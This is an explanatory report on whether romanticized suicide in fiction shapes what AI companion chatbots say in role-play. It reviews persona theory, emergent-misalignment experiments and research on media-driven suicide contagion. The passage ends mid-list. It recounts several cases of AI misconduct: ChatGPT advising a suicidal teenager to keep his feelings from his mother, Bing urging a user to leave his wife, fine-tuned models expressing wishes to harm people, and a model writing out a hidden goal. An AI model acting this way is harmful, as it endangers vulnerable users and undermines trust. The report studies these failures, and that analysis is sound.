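# How romanticized self-destruction in fiction shapes what AI models say in role-play

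## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. They learn to do this from enormous collections of human writing, including novels, and novelists have long been fond of lovers who die for each other. Millions of people now talk with models that play characters, often romantic ones, and some of these people are in despair when they do. Do stories that present dying for love as beautiful lead a model to speak of death in the same way when it plays a lover? If so, could developers prevent this by filtering those stories out of the training text, or by changing what surrounds them, without making the model's fiction worse? In this report, "romanticized self-destruction" means a portrayal of suicide, self-harm or chosen death as beautiful, loving, noble or a solution.

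An invented exchange shows the difficulty. A user has been talking for some weeks with Adrian, a ghost in a ruined house who has loved one woman for two centuries. One night the user writes that she is tired and doubts she can face another year. Adrian answers that he has kept her place beside him, and that once she crosses over, nobody will part them again.

If the user is drafting a gothic novel and the tired woman is her heroine, the reply is good. It suits the genre, and its tenderness makes Adrian sinister, since a reader will start to fear for the heroine before she does. But if the user is sixteen and the tiredness is her own, the same words reach someone who is wondering whether to stay alive. Adrian, whom she has come to love, is offering her something he presents as better than living.

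The two cases can look identical on the screen. Novels, films and games have conventions that separate the fiction from the rest of life, and people who play live-action role-playing games have safety protocols against "bleed", when a character's feelings spill over into the player's own. The literary scholars Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) point out in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* that chatbots have no settled equivalent, and that most of the users in the cases they studied did not think of the conversation as role-play. Developers have begun to treat such subjects as risky, at least for young people. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists both self-harm and romantic role-play, which Adrian's reply combines, among the subjects that call for extra care with teenagers.

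### How a model comes to play a character

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model is given the beginning of a document, predicts how it continues, and is adjusted slightly according to how far off the prediction was. This repeats across a huge collection of text. Predicting a story well means predicting what its people will do and say, so a model that becomes good at this can also produce the speech of many kinds of people, real and invented. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* calls these simulated characters "personas" and compares them to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss sensibly even though he never existed.

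After pretraining, developers post-train the model on conversations, favoring some replies and discouraging others, until it reliably produces a helpful and knowledgeable character, usually called the Assistant. Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes the model. According to the theory that gives Anthropic's piece its title, it refines a character already available from pretraining rather than creating a new kind of thing. Either way, post-training cannot cover every character a user might ask for. When a character is poorly covered, the model may fall back on its pretraining prior, which is how it would portray that sort of character after pretraining alone. For example, a developer may have carefully trained the Assistant to answer a suicidal user without considering how a two-hundred-year-old ghost should answer one.

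A persona is whichever character the model is portraying, including the default Assistant, and role-play is a conversation in which the model speaks as a character. The text already in the conversation strongly influences which character the model portrays. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Roine and colleagues recount that when Roose asked it to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake, it answered in the businesslike style it had started with.

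Companion chatbots, products built for continuing emotional or romantic conversation, set the model's persona by placing a description of the character before the conversation. The model receives that description and the dialogue so far each time it generates a reply. JanitorAI's *The Basics*, a help page for people who write characters on that site, lists the personality and scenario among the "permanent tokens", which are meant to stay available to the model throughout the chat. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and the page recommends using fewer than 2,500 permanent ones.

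Many creators write far less than the space allows. On Character.AI, a site with over 20 million monthly users in late 2024, a creator must supply only a name and a greeting, the message that opens the chat. A long description and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters are optional. Lee and Joseph (2026) collected millions of the site's chatbots for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* and found that 33% had a long description and just 4% a definition. If the creator has written two lines about a jealous prince, the rest of the character has to come from the company's training and instructions, the user's messages, and whatever the model absorbed about jealous princes from stories, which is the source this report examines.

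### The tropes

A trope is a recurring plot element. Five tropes account for most of the romanticized self-destruction in fiction, and all of them are far older than chatbots.

- Tragic romance is a love story whose obstacles end in death where a comedy would have ended in marriage. In Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet* the lovers die within moments of each other, and their families make peace over the bodies.
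- In a suicide pact two people agree to die together. Chikamatsu's puppet play *The Love Suicides at Sonezaki* (1703) follows a clerk and a courtesan who cannot marry, and its closing lines hold them up as models of true love.
- Devotion unto death makes dying the proof of love, or makes outliving the beloved unthinkable. Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde* ends with Isolde singing in rapture over Tristan's body and sinking lifeless upon it.
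- Reunion after death turns dying into a way back to someone. Heathcliff, in Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*, goes to his death longing for Catherine, and a boy on the moor later swears he has seen Heathcliff walking with a woman.
- Sacrifice for the beloved gives the death a use. In Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* Sydney Carton takes the place of a condemned man because the woman he loves is that man's wife.

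These categories overlap. Adrian promises a reunion after death, and one more line ("come to me, if you love me") would make that promise a demand for devotion as well. Carton differs from the others because his death saves somebody, and few readers would call it suicide in the ordinary sense. He belongs on the list because a despairing person can borrow his reasoning and conclude that others would be better off without them.

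Romance is common among companion characters. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular Character.AI characters and found that 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user. In 18% the attachment was unhealthy, with words such as "obsessive" and "overprotective", compared with 9% in a random sample of 1,000 characters. One popular character is described as someone who "will kill for you". Lee and Joseph sorted greetings of up to 500 letters by theme and found a cluster in which someone catches the user self-harming and then comforts them. These findings are related to the five tropes but don't measure how common they are. Kieserman and colleagues coded for power, attachment and violence, not for pacts or afterlives, and a description shows what its creator wanted, not what the character went on to say.

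### Depicting, romanticizing, encouraging

A model can do three different things with self-destruction, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Depicting self-destruction means only showing it. Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* depicts a suicide at length. Emma Bovary has learned about love from novels and expects a death like the ones in them, but her death is slow and ugly, and it helps no one.

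Romanticizing self-destruction means making the death attractive or having it bring a reward. Guidance on portraying suicide describes this in practical terms. *How to Write About Suicide and Self-Harm* (Blackman, 2020), a novelist's summary of advice from the UK's Society of Authors and the helpline charity Samaritans, emphasizes "reward", in which the character finds freedom or release in death, or the others see the error of their ways. *Romeo and Juliet* clearly fails that standard. Mindframe's *Quick reference guide for depicting suicide on stage and screen*, from an Australian program, warns against music, lighting and settings that glamorize a suicide, and against making it the logical or inevitable result of the plot. Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) advises newsrooms to be wary of readers' comments about the dead person having gone to "a better place".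 Adrian promises much the same thing in old-fashioned language. These guides are meant for human writers and audiences, and nobody has shown that their criteria apply unchanged to chatbots, but they give a reader specific things to look for in a transcript.

To encourage is to push an actual person toward the act, which can be done without making the act seem beautiful. Roine and colleagues quote ChatGPT messages from lawsuits, including one advising a suicidal teenager that it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother. That message isn't romantic, but it may well be more dangerous than a page of Wagner because it closes off a source of help.

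In a novel or an opera, the three are fairly easy to keep apart because the characters address each other. Isolde sings to Tristan, and the audience only overhears. In role-play, the user plays the person addressed, so the "you" in Adrian's reply refers to both the heroine and the girl at the keyboard. A line that would only romanticize self-destruction in a novel can therefore encourage it in role-play, depending on who is reading and in what state. This makes the problem hard to measure, because a test that counts every mention of suicide as a failure would reject Flaubert's fiction, while one that looks only for outright urging would miss replies like Adrian's.

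### The chain the question assumes

The worry about stories rests on four successive claims: romanticized self-destruction appears in the training text, the model learns the trope, the trope surfaces when the model takes on a suitable persona, and it affects the user. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and that evidence varies widely in quality.

Finding out whether the trope appears in training text requires examining the training collections. Companies rarely disclose these, but they certainly contain fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes BookCorpus, a set of about seven thousand novels, including romances, that was used to train the first GPT. It also cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that roughly a third of some 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Collections that large almost certainly include lovers' deaths. But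 these figures don't show how many such deaths the books contain or what share of them are romanticized, and designing a filter would require both numbers.

If a model has learned the trope, thwarted love makes a beautiful death more likely in what it writes next, even in conversations that never mention Shakespeare. This is a stronger claim than that the model can recite the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the training text and measure how the model's output changes. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus novels. Adding the novels markedly changed how the model produced characters. However, BERT dates from 2018 and isn't a chatbot that users form romantic attachments to.

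*Story Imprinting* (2026) studies a model closer to present-day chatbots. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about human beings. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. It never did so with polite users. So a model can pick up behavior from characters in stories and show it in its own replies during ordinary conversation. However, the researchers used the stories in a short final stage of training rather than scattering them throughout pretraining, and the behavior had nothing to do with love or death.

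To test the third claim, that the trope surfaces in a persona, researchers look at what models write, either in real chat logs or in conversations with simulated users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) includes a scenario in which a simulated user with depression tells a romantic partner about self-harm and asks to hear that it isn't really a problem. Tests like this can show that a companion gives a bad answer, but not where the answer came from. It may have come from stories in the training data, but the character description may also have asked for a doomed lover, or the user may have brought the imagery. The model may also just be agreeing with the user, as chatbots are known to do. Roine and colleagues call this pattern "yes, and yes", after the "yes, and" of improvised theater.

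Roine and colleagues nevertheless state the story hypothesis more boldly than anyone else. They write that ChatGPT, in its messages to one young man before his suicide, had reached the end of "a narrative arc latent in its training data", one in which struggle leads to a poetic and deserved death. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on excerpts selected by the families' lawyers, as Roine and colleagues acknowledge, and close reading of a transcript cannot show what was in the training data. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that plot conventions, such as conflict resolving in transformation, may steer long conversations.

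The effect on the user is the hardest to study, because researchers can't ethically assign despairing people to use a chatbot that romanticizes death. The evidence is indirect and comes from court cases, surveys of people who use companion chatbots, and research on older media, including studies of the Werther effect, a rise in suicidal behavior after a media portrayal of suicide. But a novel can't reply to its readers or address them by name, so it is unclear whether the older findings underestimate a chatbot's effect or are simply a poor guide to it.

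No study found so far tests the whole chain. Researchers who can alter a model's training text have mostly measured other behavior, such as bad advice, while those who study companion chatbots work with finished products whose training text they cannot see. Even if every link were proven, that would not show that the stories are the main danger, because a model trained on no love stories could have produced the message about the boy's mother.

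## Theories of why a character follows the plot it resembles

Suppose a model playing Adrian invites the user to join him in death, although nothing in its instructions called for this. One explanation is that the model has recognized what kind of story it is in and is continuing it. This explanation is based on a fairly well developed theory, the persona selection model. But more mundane explanations could account for the same line, and if one of them is right, removing every tragic novel from the training data might not solve the problem.

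### From imitating authors to selecting personas

The theory began with the question of whether a language model infers who wrote a text when it isn't told. Knowing the author would help it predict the text, since a physicist and a flat-earther finish the same sentence differently. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without labeling the authors. Partway through an article, the network's internal activity predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial activity to a pattern typical of one type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

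Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to characters. The description that opens a conversation is always short, so the dialogue extends or overwrites it. At each point many characters still fit what has been said, and each reply narrows the range without the model ever committing to one. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never picks an object but keeps the answers consistent. The characters and plots come from the training text, which includes novels and screenplays. Because the love triangle is a familiar trope, they write, a suitably prompted model will begin to play the rejected lover. This fits Bing's conversation with Roose fairly well, but they offer it as an illustration and ran no experiment.

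Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah gave the theory its current name in February 2026, in the Anthropic piece that the previous section drew on. They claim no originality for the idea. Their version goes like this:

1. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, meaning a wide range of possible characters, some more probable than others.
2. Post-training works like evidence about who the Assistant is. Each example raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't.
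3. The result is still a distribution, though a narrower one, and the conversation narrows it further each time someone uses the model.
4. To predict what the product will do, ask what the resulting character would do.

The piece is about the Assistant, and most of the evidence in post-training concerns how a helpful AI behaves. For Adrian, the model starts from the pretraining prior and has to rely more on the description and the conversation to narrow down the character.

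### The evidence and its limits

Marks, Lindsey and Olah rely heavily on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, after training on code with hidden security holes, models began to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use old-fashioned bird names, started answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said the United States had 38 states. The theory explains both results by the sort of person who would have written the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code may well be malicious, and someone who uses obsolete bird names probably lived long ago.

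The experiment with the closest bearing on fiction involved an invented AI called Pangolin. Researchers trained a model on statements that Pangolin answers in German, but showed it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. So a description of a character can change how a model plays that character, which is roughly what a novel would have to do. (Anthropic has also found that an AI's name alone changes its behavior.)

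There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found a persona feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a type of character. They could increase or reduce the misaligned behavior by adjusting this feature, which was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotion in models' internal activity just as well before post-training as after. Post-training had therefore not created the capacity to represent emotion, though a model can represent grief without using that representation to choose a plot.

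One example looks very much like a model repeating a trope from fiction. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing a secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock motive in stories about AI taking over the world. Its post-training probably didn't reward that answer. But the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, so the model only had to choose which one.

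In general, the theory explains results more easily than it predicts them. If models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, that could also have counted as support for the theory, because most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious programmers. The examples in that study were blatant enough to make malice a reasonable reading, but the theory would deserve more confidence if it had predicted the result.

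Marks, Lindsey and Olah say they are unsure how complete their account is. One possibility they leave open is that the model may be simulating a whole story with the Assistant in it. They mention *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out sympathetic and ends up corrupted. A character in such a story needn't intend where the plot is going. Adrian could be gentle and sincere in every line while the conversation moves toward death, and someone who examined only his personality would miss it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah have no experiment that isolates this effect.

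### The story mixture

The idea can be written as a formula. A vertical bar means "given":

P(next line | conversation) = the sum, over all possible stories, of P(next line | story, conversation) × P(story | conversation)

The probability of a next line is its average probability across the possible stories, with each story weighted by how probable it is given the conversation so far. Adrian's invitation might be common in a tragic romance and very rare in a conversation with a helpful assistant. In that case, the model's chance of producing it depends mostly on how probable the romance has become.

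In a toy example with invented numbers, there are only two possible stories, a tragic romance and a helpful-assistant conversation. The odds of the romance start at 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. If every turn is twice as likely to occur in the romance as in the assistant conversation, each turn doubles those odds. After three turns they are 8 to 50, or about 14%. After six they are 64 to 50, or about 56%, and after ten the probability of the romance is about 95%.

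Suppose the invitation has a 30% chance of being the next line in the romance and a 0.1% chance in the assistant conversation. Its overall probability is about 0.7% at the start and about 17% after six turns, although no single turn was alarming.

The character's own replies count as turns too, so one gloomy reply makes another more likely. It might seem that a conversation could talk itself into tragedy this way with no help from the user. For a perfect predictor, it couldn't on average. If the model draws its replies from the mixture, some push toward the romance and some push away, and across many conversations these cancel out. A consistent drift toward the romance has to come from the user's messages, from the character description, or from something the formula leaves out. (A conversation that is already a romance can still become deadlier as its plot advances.)

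Real models follow something like this arithmetic, at least in simple tests. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same formula with "latent concepts" in place of stories. They showed a small Llama model up to 128 answers that fitted a persona, then asked whether it would say various statements. One persona was psychopathic, and another believed that life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then steeply, then leveled off. An equation based on the odds predicted results that weren't used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98.

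They also found that evidence builds more slowly than in the toy example, because each additional answer counts for less than the one before. If the total evidence grew with the square root of the number of turns, the romance would take about 32 turns, instead of six, to become the more likely story. The steep middle stretch remains, so a long conversation that seems stable could still change suddenly. But the findings come mostly from yes-or-no answers by small models, with every example pointing the same way. Real conversations are messier, and nobody has measured the odds for a love story.

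### Where the starting odds come from

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the starting odds reflect how many tragic romances the training text contains. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for a story 20,000 times in all, with no further guidance. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent there as in contemporary novels. Yet the pattern was rare in the pretraining text of OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. The most likely source was post-training, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one of the 11 words typical of the pattern. Those stories made up a larger share of the material used to teach the model which replies people prefer.

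A few thousand examples later in training may influence a model more than a much larger amount of pretraining text. If this is also true of stories about doomed lovers, filtering only the pretraining data could miss the most influential texts. But Hamilton and Mimno didn't remove those examples and retrain, so they have found a likely source without proving that it is the cause.

Post-training can also make stories tamer. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) compared how four versions of one OLMo model, from pretrained to fully post-trained, continued the same human-written stories. With post-training, conflict and surprise became less common and neutral sentences more common, while other emotions stayed comparatively stable. This could make a deployed model less likely to write tragedy than its pretraining would suggest. It may not help much with Adrian, though, because his invitation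 is calm and affectionate and has no conflict to reduce.

### Rival explanations

The model may simply be mirroring the user. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 companion conversations posted on Reddit as screenshots and found that the chatbots' emotions closely followed the users'. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* reports that supportive mirroring was the most common kind of reply from the companion app Replika, and that the harm was concentrated in those replies rather than in hostile ones. On this account, a user who writes longingly about rest gets longing back, even without any influence from fiction. The screenshots are short and people chose which ones to post, so they may exaggerate the pattern. They also can't separate mirroring from the story mixture, since a despairing message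 is itself evidence that the story is a sad one.

A more mundane possibility is that the model is following the character description. A creator who writes that a character "would die for her" has more or less asked for the trope, and a model that follows instructions will produce it. This probably explains many cases, but it explains less when the description is only a line or two long, as many on Character.AI are.

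A company might also have trained its model, deliberately or not, to keep people talking. In a thought experiment by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, a model rewarded for engagement learns to switch personas whenever the user seems bored, even though none of the personas wants to hold anyone's attention. Such training could reinforce declarations of undying love because users reply to them. But an engagement reward explains the trope only partly, since it should favor "don't leave me" over an invitation to die.

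Gaps in safety training are a different sort of explanation, because they account for why nothing stops the character. The Assistant's training on how to respond to suicidal users may not carry over when the model plays a ghost. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from its Assistant persona, along a direction in its internal activity that researchers call the Assistant Axis. But a character that safety training doesn't reach could also be cold or evasive, or could change the subject, so these gaps don't explain why this one offers a reunion in the afterlife.

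Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona theory most directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that ordinary learning from data is enough to explain emergent misalignment. They took 822 everyday prompts and measured how close each one lay, in the model's internal activity, to a set of harmful training examples. Then they trained the model on those examples and had another model score its answers for evil. Prompts closer to the harmful examples tended to get worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score across 12 combinations of model and training set. Format also mattered, as rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

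They then compared this with models they had only told to be evil. The average correlation was close to zero, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. In one of the four, it was as strong under the evil instruction as after training, and in another it was strong in the opposite direction. And the persona theory doesn't require a complete switch. A model whose distribution of characters shifts with context should also behave worst in situations like the ones it was trained on. The experiments do show that closeness to the training data can predict behavior even if we don't know what kind of character is speaking.

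Two other studies offer some support for this view. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually grows as the model fits its training data better, as one would expect of ordinary learning. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to reform after a few good examples, but this apparent change of character depended largely on response length. The quick, apparently lasting recovery disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths.

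### How to tell them apart

The most informative test is one in which neither the user nor the character description mentions death. Adrian is no use for this, because a ghost brings death with him. Take instead two young men in love with the user, and give them the same personality in the same number of words. One lives in Renaissance Verona, where his family is feuding with hers. The other lives in Regency England, where his aunt disapproves of the match. Stories like the first tend to end in a tomb and stories like the second in a wedding. The user chats pleasantly with both about the weather and their plans. Each explanation then makes a prediction that the others don't:

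| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model continues the story it resembles | The Verona lover brings up dying for love unprompted, and does so more often than the Regency one |
| It mirrors the user | Neither lover raises death first; both do so once the user sounds despairing, and stop when she cheers up |
| It obeys the description | Adding "doomed" to either description produces the trope and deleting the word removes it, whatever the user's mood |
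| Its training rewarded engagement | The trope is rarer in a version of the model from before that training; afterwards it increases for both lovers, especially when the user tries to leave |
| Safety training has gaps | Both lovers respond badly to a despairing user whom the default Assistant handles well, and safety training on a few unrelated characters largely fixes this |
| Ordinary learning from similar text | Closeness to romantic death scenes in the training data predicts the trope better than the type of character does, and training on the same scenes in another format weakens it |

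No study found so far makes this comparison. Several of the explanations could be true at once. For example, the words might come from a story, a user's despair might make the model more likely to follow that story, and safety training might not cover that kind of reply.

Even a clear difference between Verona and England would not show where the model learned the story, which could have been in pretraining or from a small batch of post-training examples. Running the same test on the model before and after post-training would help to distinguish the two. If the difference is already there after pretraining, filtering or relabeling novels might reduce it. If it appears only later, the developer should examine the much smaller collection of post-training stories. If neither lover mentions death until the user does, changing the novels would probably achieve little, and the developer would do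 better to work on how the model responds to despair.

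## Studies of what fictional suicide does to readers and viewers

People worried about romanticized deaths in fiction long before language models existed, and for the past fifty years researchers have tried to measure the danger, mostly by counting suicides after newspaper stories and television dramas. Their work bears on the last claim in the chain, that romanticized self-destruction affects the person who encounters it. The evidence is fairly good for news about real people and much weaker for fiction.

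### Werther and his readers

Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. Its hero, Werther, kills himself after Charlotte, the woman he loves, marries another man. In his farewell letter he tells her, "I go before you," and promises that they will be reunited after death, when he will claim her in heaven and hold her forever. An 1861 essay, *The Æsthetics of Suicide*, quotes the passage at length and accuses the novel of teaching that suicide was becoming and beautiful.

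Young men copied Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat, some cities banned the book, and a story spread that many readers were copying his death. Scholars still repeat that story. Domaradzki (2021) writes in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a review of 108 papers, that many suicides across Europe followed the novel.

The documentary evidence is thin. Mellmann (2013), in *Was man wissen kann* ("What One Can Know"), lists 15 alleged cases, most of which earlier scholars had collected. Thirteen date from 1790 or before and two from the 1830s. All rest on what other people said about the dead person, with one possible exception, a set of letters by an army captain that may not be genuine. Many of Goethe's critics wanted to prove the book dangerous, and Mellmann argues that they would have recorded any clear cases in detail.

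*The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther* (2023) searched German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers and found eight more suicides, dating from 1780 to 1903, that the press had connected with the novel. The press usually made the connection because the book was found beside the body or mentioned in a suicide note. The newspapers wrote far more about the "epidemic" than about any particular person who died in it.

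Nobody can check whether suicides rose overall, because reliable figures for the period don't exist. Even the 1861 essay, which blames the novel, dates the increase in suicide to the whole second half of the eighteenth century and describes the book as expressing a despair that was already widespread. That despair could explain both the deaths and the book's success. A few readers may well have imitated Werther, but the evidence doesn't support the claim of an epidemic.

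The term "Werther effect" comes from research on newspaper stories rather than fiction. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides rose after the *New York Times* ran stories about suicide. This contradicted Émile Durkheim, who had argued in 1897 that imitation was too rare to affect a society's suicide rate. Phillips named the effect after Werther, the hero of a novel published two centuries earlier, but noted that nobody had conclusively shown widespread imitation of Werther himself.

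### Love suicides in Osaka

Chikamatsu's play *The Love Suicides at Sonezaki* is a second historical case. According to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Chikamatsu Monzaemon*, a real double suicide at the Sonezaki shrine in 1703 inspired the play. The entry translates *shinjū*, the word for such a death, as "sincerity of heart". In *Creating a Public*, a dissertation on these plays, Browne (2017) writes that Chikamatsu turned love suicide from scandalous gossip into the purest expression of true love. Love suicides increased afterwards and were most frequent between 1704 and 1716. The government later banned both love suicides and plays about them.

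Each part of this apparent sequence of cause, effect and official remedy is doubtful. Couples were already dying this way before 1703, and playwrights took their plots from recent deaths, so more deaths would also have produced more plays. Official histories hardly mention the subject, and most of the surviving sources are plays, songs and tales, so deaths will seem more common in periods when such stories were in fashion.

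The couples also had other reasons for despair. Typically the man had little money and the woman was a prostitute whose contract he couldn't afford to buy out. Browne notes, in another context, that an earthquake and an eruption of Mount Fuji in 1707, followed by city fires in 1708, 1711 and 1716, were especially hard on Osaka's commoners.

The ban also doesn't prove that officials had seen an epidemic of imitation. Browne places it among the Kyōhō Reforms, in which the shogun Yoshimune tried to restore the dominance of the samurai. The plays gave shop clerks and prostitutes a form of honor that didn't depend on rank, and Browne argues that this was what threatened the government. Officials may have feared copycats too, but they could have banned the plays out of that fear without having seen any.

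### Counting deaths after a broadcast

Modern researchers have official statistics, and the better studies analyze them as an interrupted time series. Researchers take monthly suicide counts from the years before a program came out and fit a model that accounts for the long-term trend, the seasonal pattern and the similarity between neighboring months. They extend the model past the release date to estimate how many people would have died by suicide without the program. The rate ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by the expected number, so 118 deaths where 100 were expected gives a ratio of 1.18. A ratio of 1 means the actual number matched the expected one.

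In this design, anything else that changed at the same time can affect the ratio, and researchers don't know whether the people who died had seen the program, so it is hard to estimate the risk to a viewer. Suppose half of a country's teenagers watched a series, viewers and non-viewers began with the same risk, and the ratio for all teenagers was 1.18. If the series caused every extra death, the ratio among viewers was 1.36. If something else caused them, the series may have had no effect on anyone.

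Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, combined the results of such before-and-after studies. From 3,696 publications they kept 12 studies, half about suicides and half about attempts. None had a low risk of bias. They based their main estimates on the four studies with a moderate risk, then checked these by adding the eight with a serious risk.

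| Outcome | Studies combined | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 2 with moderate risk of bias | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) |
| Suicide | All 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) |
| Suicide attempts | 2 with moderate risk of bias | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) |
| Suicide attempts | All 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) |

The confidence interval shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved the estimate. The better studies of suicide attempts are compatible with both a large increase and no increase.

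The estimate of 1.18 in the first row comes from two studies, one using American data and the other Canadian. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series in which a 17-year-old girl kills herself, so the estimate covers a single series in two neighboring countries. The authors also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. They considered it likely for the studies of suicide and possible for those of attempts. If they are right, the typical effect of such portrayals is probably smaller than the table suggests.

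Two of the review's authors had led the two *13 Reasons Why* studies, and one of them helped rate the studies for bias. To their credit, they reran both analyses to allow for a possible effect of publicity in the month before the release.

An earlier meta-analysis, by Christopher Ferguson in 2019, found no evidence that fictional suicides lead to imitation. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it mixed experiments with population statistics and suicides with symptoms of depression, left out several key studies, and didn't assess quality in a structured way. The objection about mixing is a good one, because an experiment that measures viewers' moods after a film could easily miss a rare effect on deaths. But their stricter selection leaves only one television series, *13 Reasons Why*, and a reader could accept their figure for it without extending it to fiction in general.

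The figures for that series are also open to dispute. Bridge and colleagues also reported an increase in the United States, in data that Romer later reanalyzed, but they studied much the same deaths, so their result is not independent confirmation. The estimated increase also depends heavily on how many deaths were expected without the series. If youth suicide was already rising, an analyst who projects a steeper rise will find fewer extra deaths to attribute to the series.

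*13 Reasons Why* is an imperfect test of the effects of stories about dying for love, because its heroine isn't joining a lover in the next world. Critics objected that it showed the death explicitly, made seeking help look futile, and suggested that a suicide might benefit other people. That last point is close to the "reward" that British novelists are advised to avoid. None of the 12 studies concerned a book. In 2020, Chen and colleagues did compare books with annual suicide rates, and found that nonfiction about suicide predicted the rates while novels about it did not. So the evidence is weakest for written fiction, the kind that most resembles a chatbot's replies.

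### Real deaths in the news

The evidence on news is broader. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which suicides rose by about 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. The 13% figure is more trustworthy than the 18% for *13 Reasons Why* because it doesn't depend on a single event.

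In Domaradzki's rougher overview of the whole field, 69 of 98 original studies found that media stories did harm, 16 found no imitation, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. Most of the studies were about real deaths. One analysis that Domaradzki cites found that studies of real suicides were about four times as likely to detect imitation as studies of fictional ones, which doesn't mean the effect itself was four times as large. Almost none of this research is experimental. It consists largely of before-and-after comparisons and surveys, according to *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (2023).

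Who died also seems to matter. Suicides rise after entertainers and political figures die by suicide, but not after famous villains do. A common explanation is identification, the idea that people are more likely to imitate someone who resembles them or whom they admire. A companion character could fit both descriptions, since users can pick one who shares their troubles and whom they adore.

Whether Adrian is more or less dangerous than a real singer who died by suicide depends on why the evidence of an effect is stronger for news than for fiction. If people respond to knowing that someone really died, a fictional ghost like Adrian should have less influence. If they respond to how attached they feel, he could have more. Celebrities are both real and loved, so researchers can't separate the two explanations by studying celebrity suicides.

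### Stories about surviving a crisis

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or behavior after people read or watch stories about someone coping with a crisis. Researchers named it after the bird catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who is about to kill himself when three boys talk him out of it. The effect is easier to study than the Werther effect because researchers can ethically assign people to read a hopeful story.

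Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, tested how a story about coping with a suicidal crisis affected 172 adult patients in Vienna, nearly all of them in hospital. The researchers excluded anyone at imminent risk. They randomly assigned 92 patients to read a two-page newspaper interview with someone who had prepared for a suicide attempt, called a crisis line instead, and recovered. The other 80 read about someone campaigning to rebuild a lakeside railway. Both articles included a short notice about the crisis line. The patients filled in questionnaires before reading, straight afterwards and a week later.

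The effects were small and not all in the same direction. The usual measure of effect size is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small.

- Among the 99 patients with mood disorders such as depression, suicidal thoughts were lower than in the comparison group a week later (*d* = −0.15).
- Among the 73 with other diagnoses, they were higher immediately after reading (*d* = 0.19).
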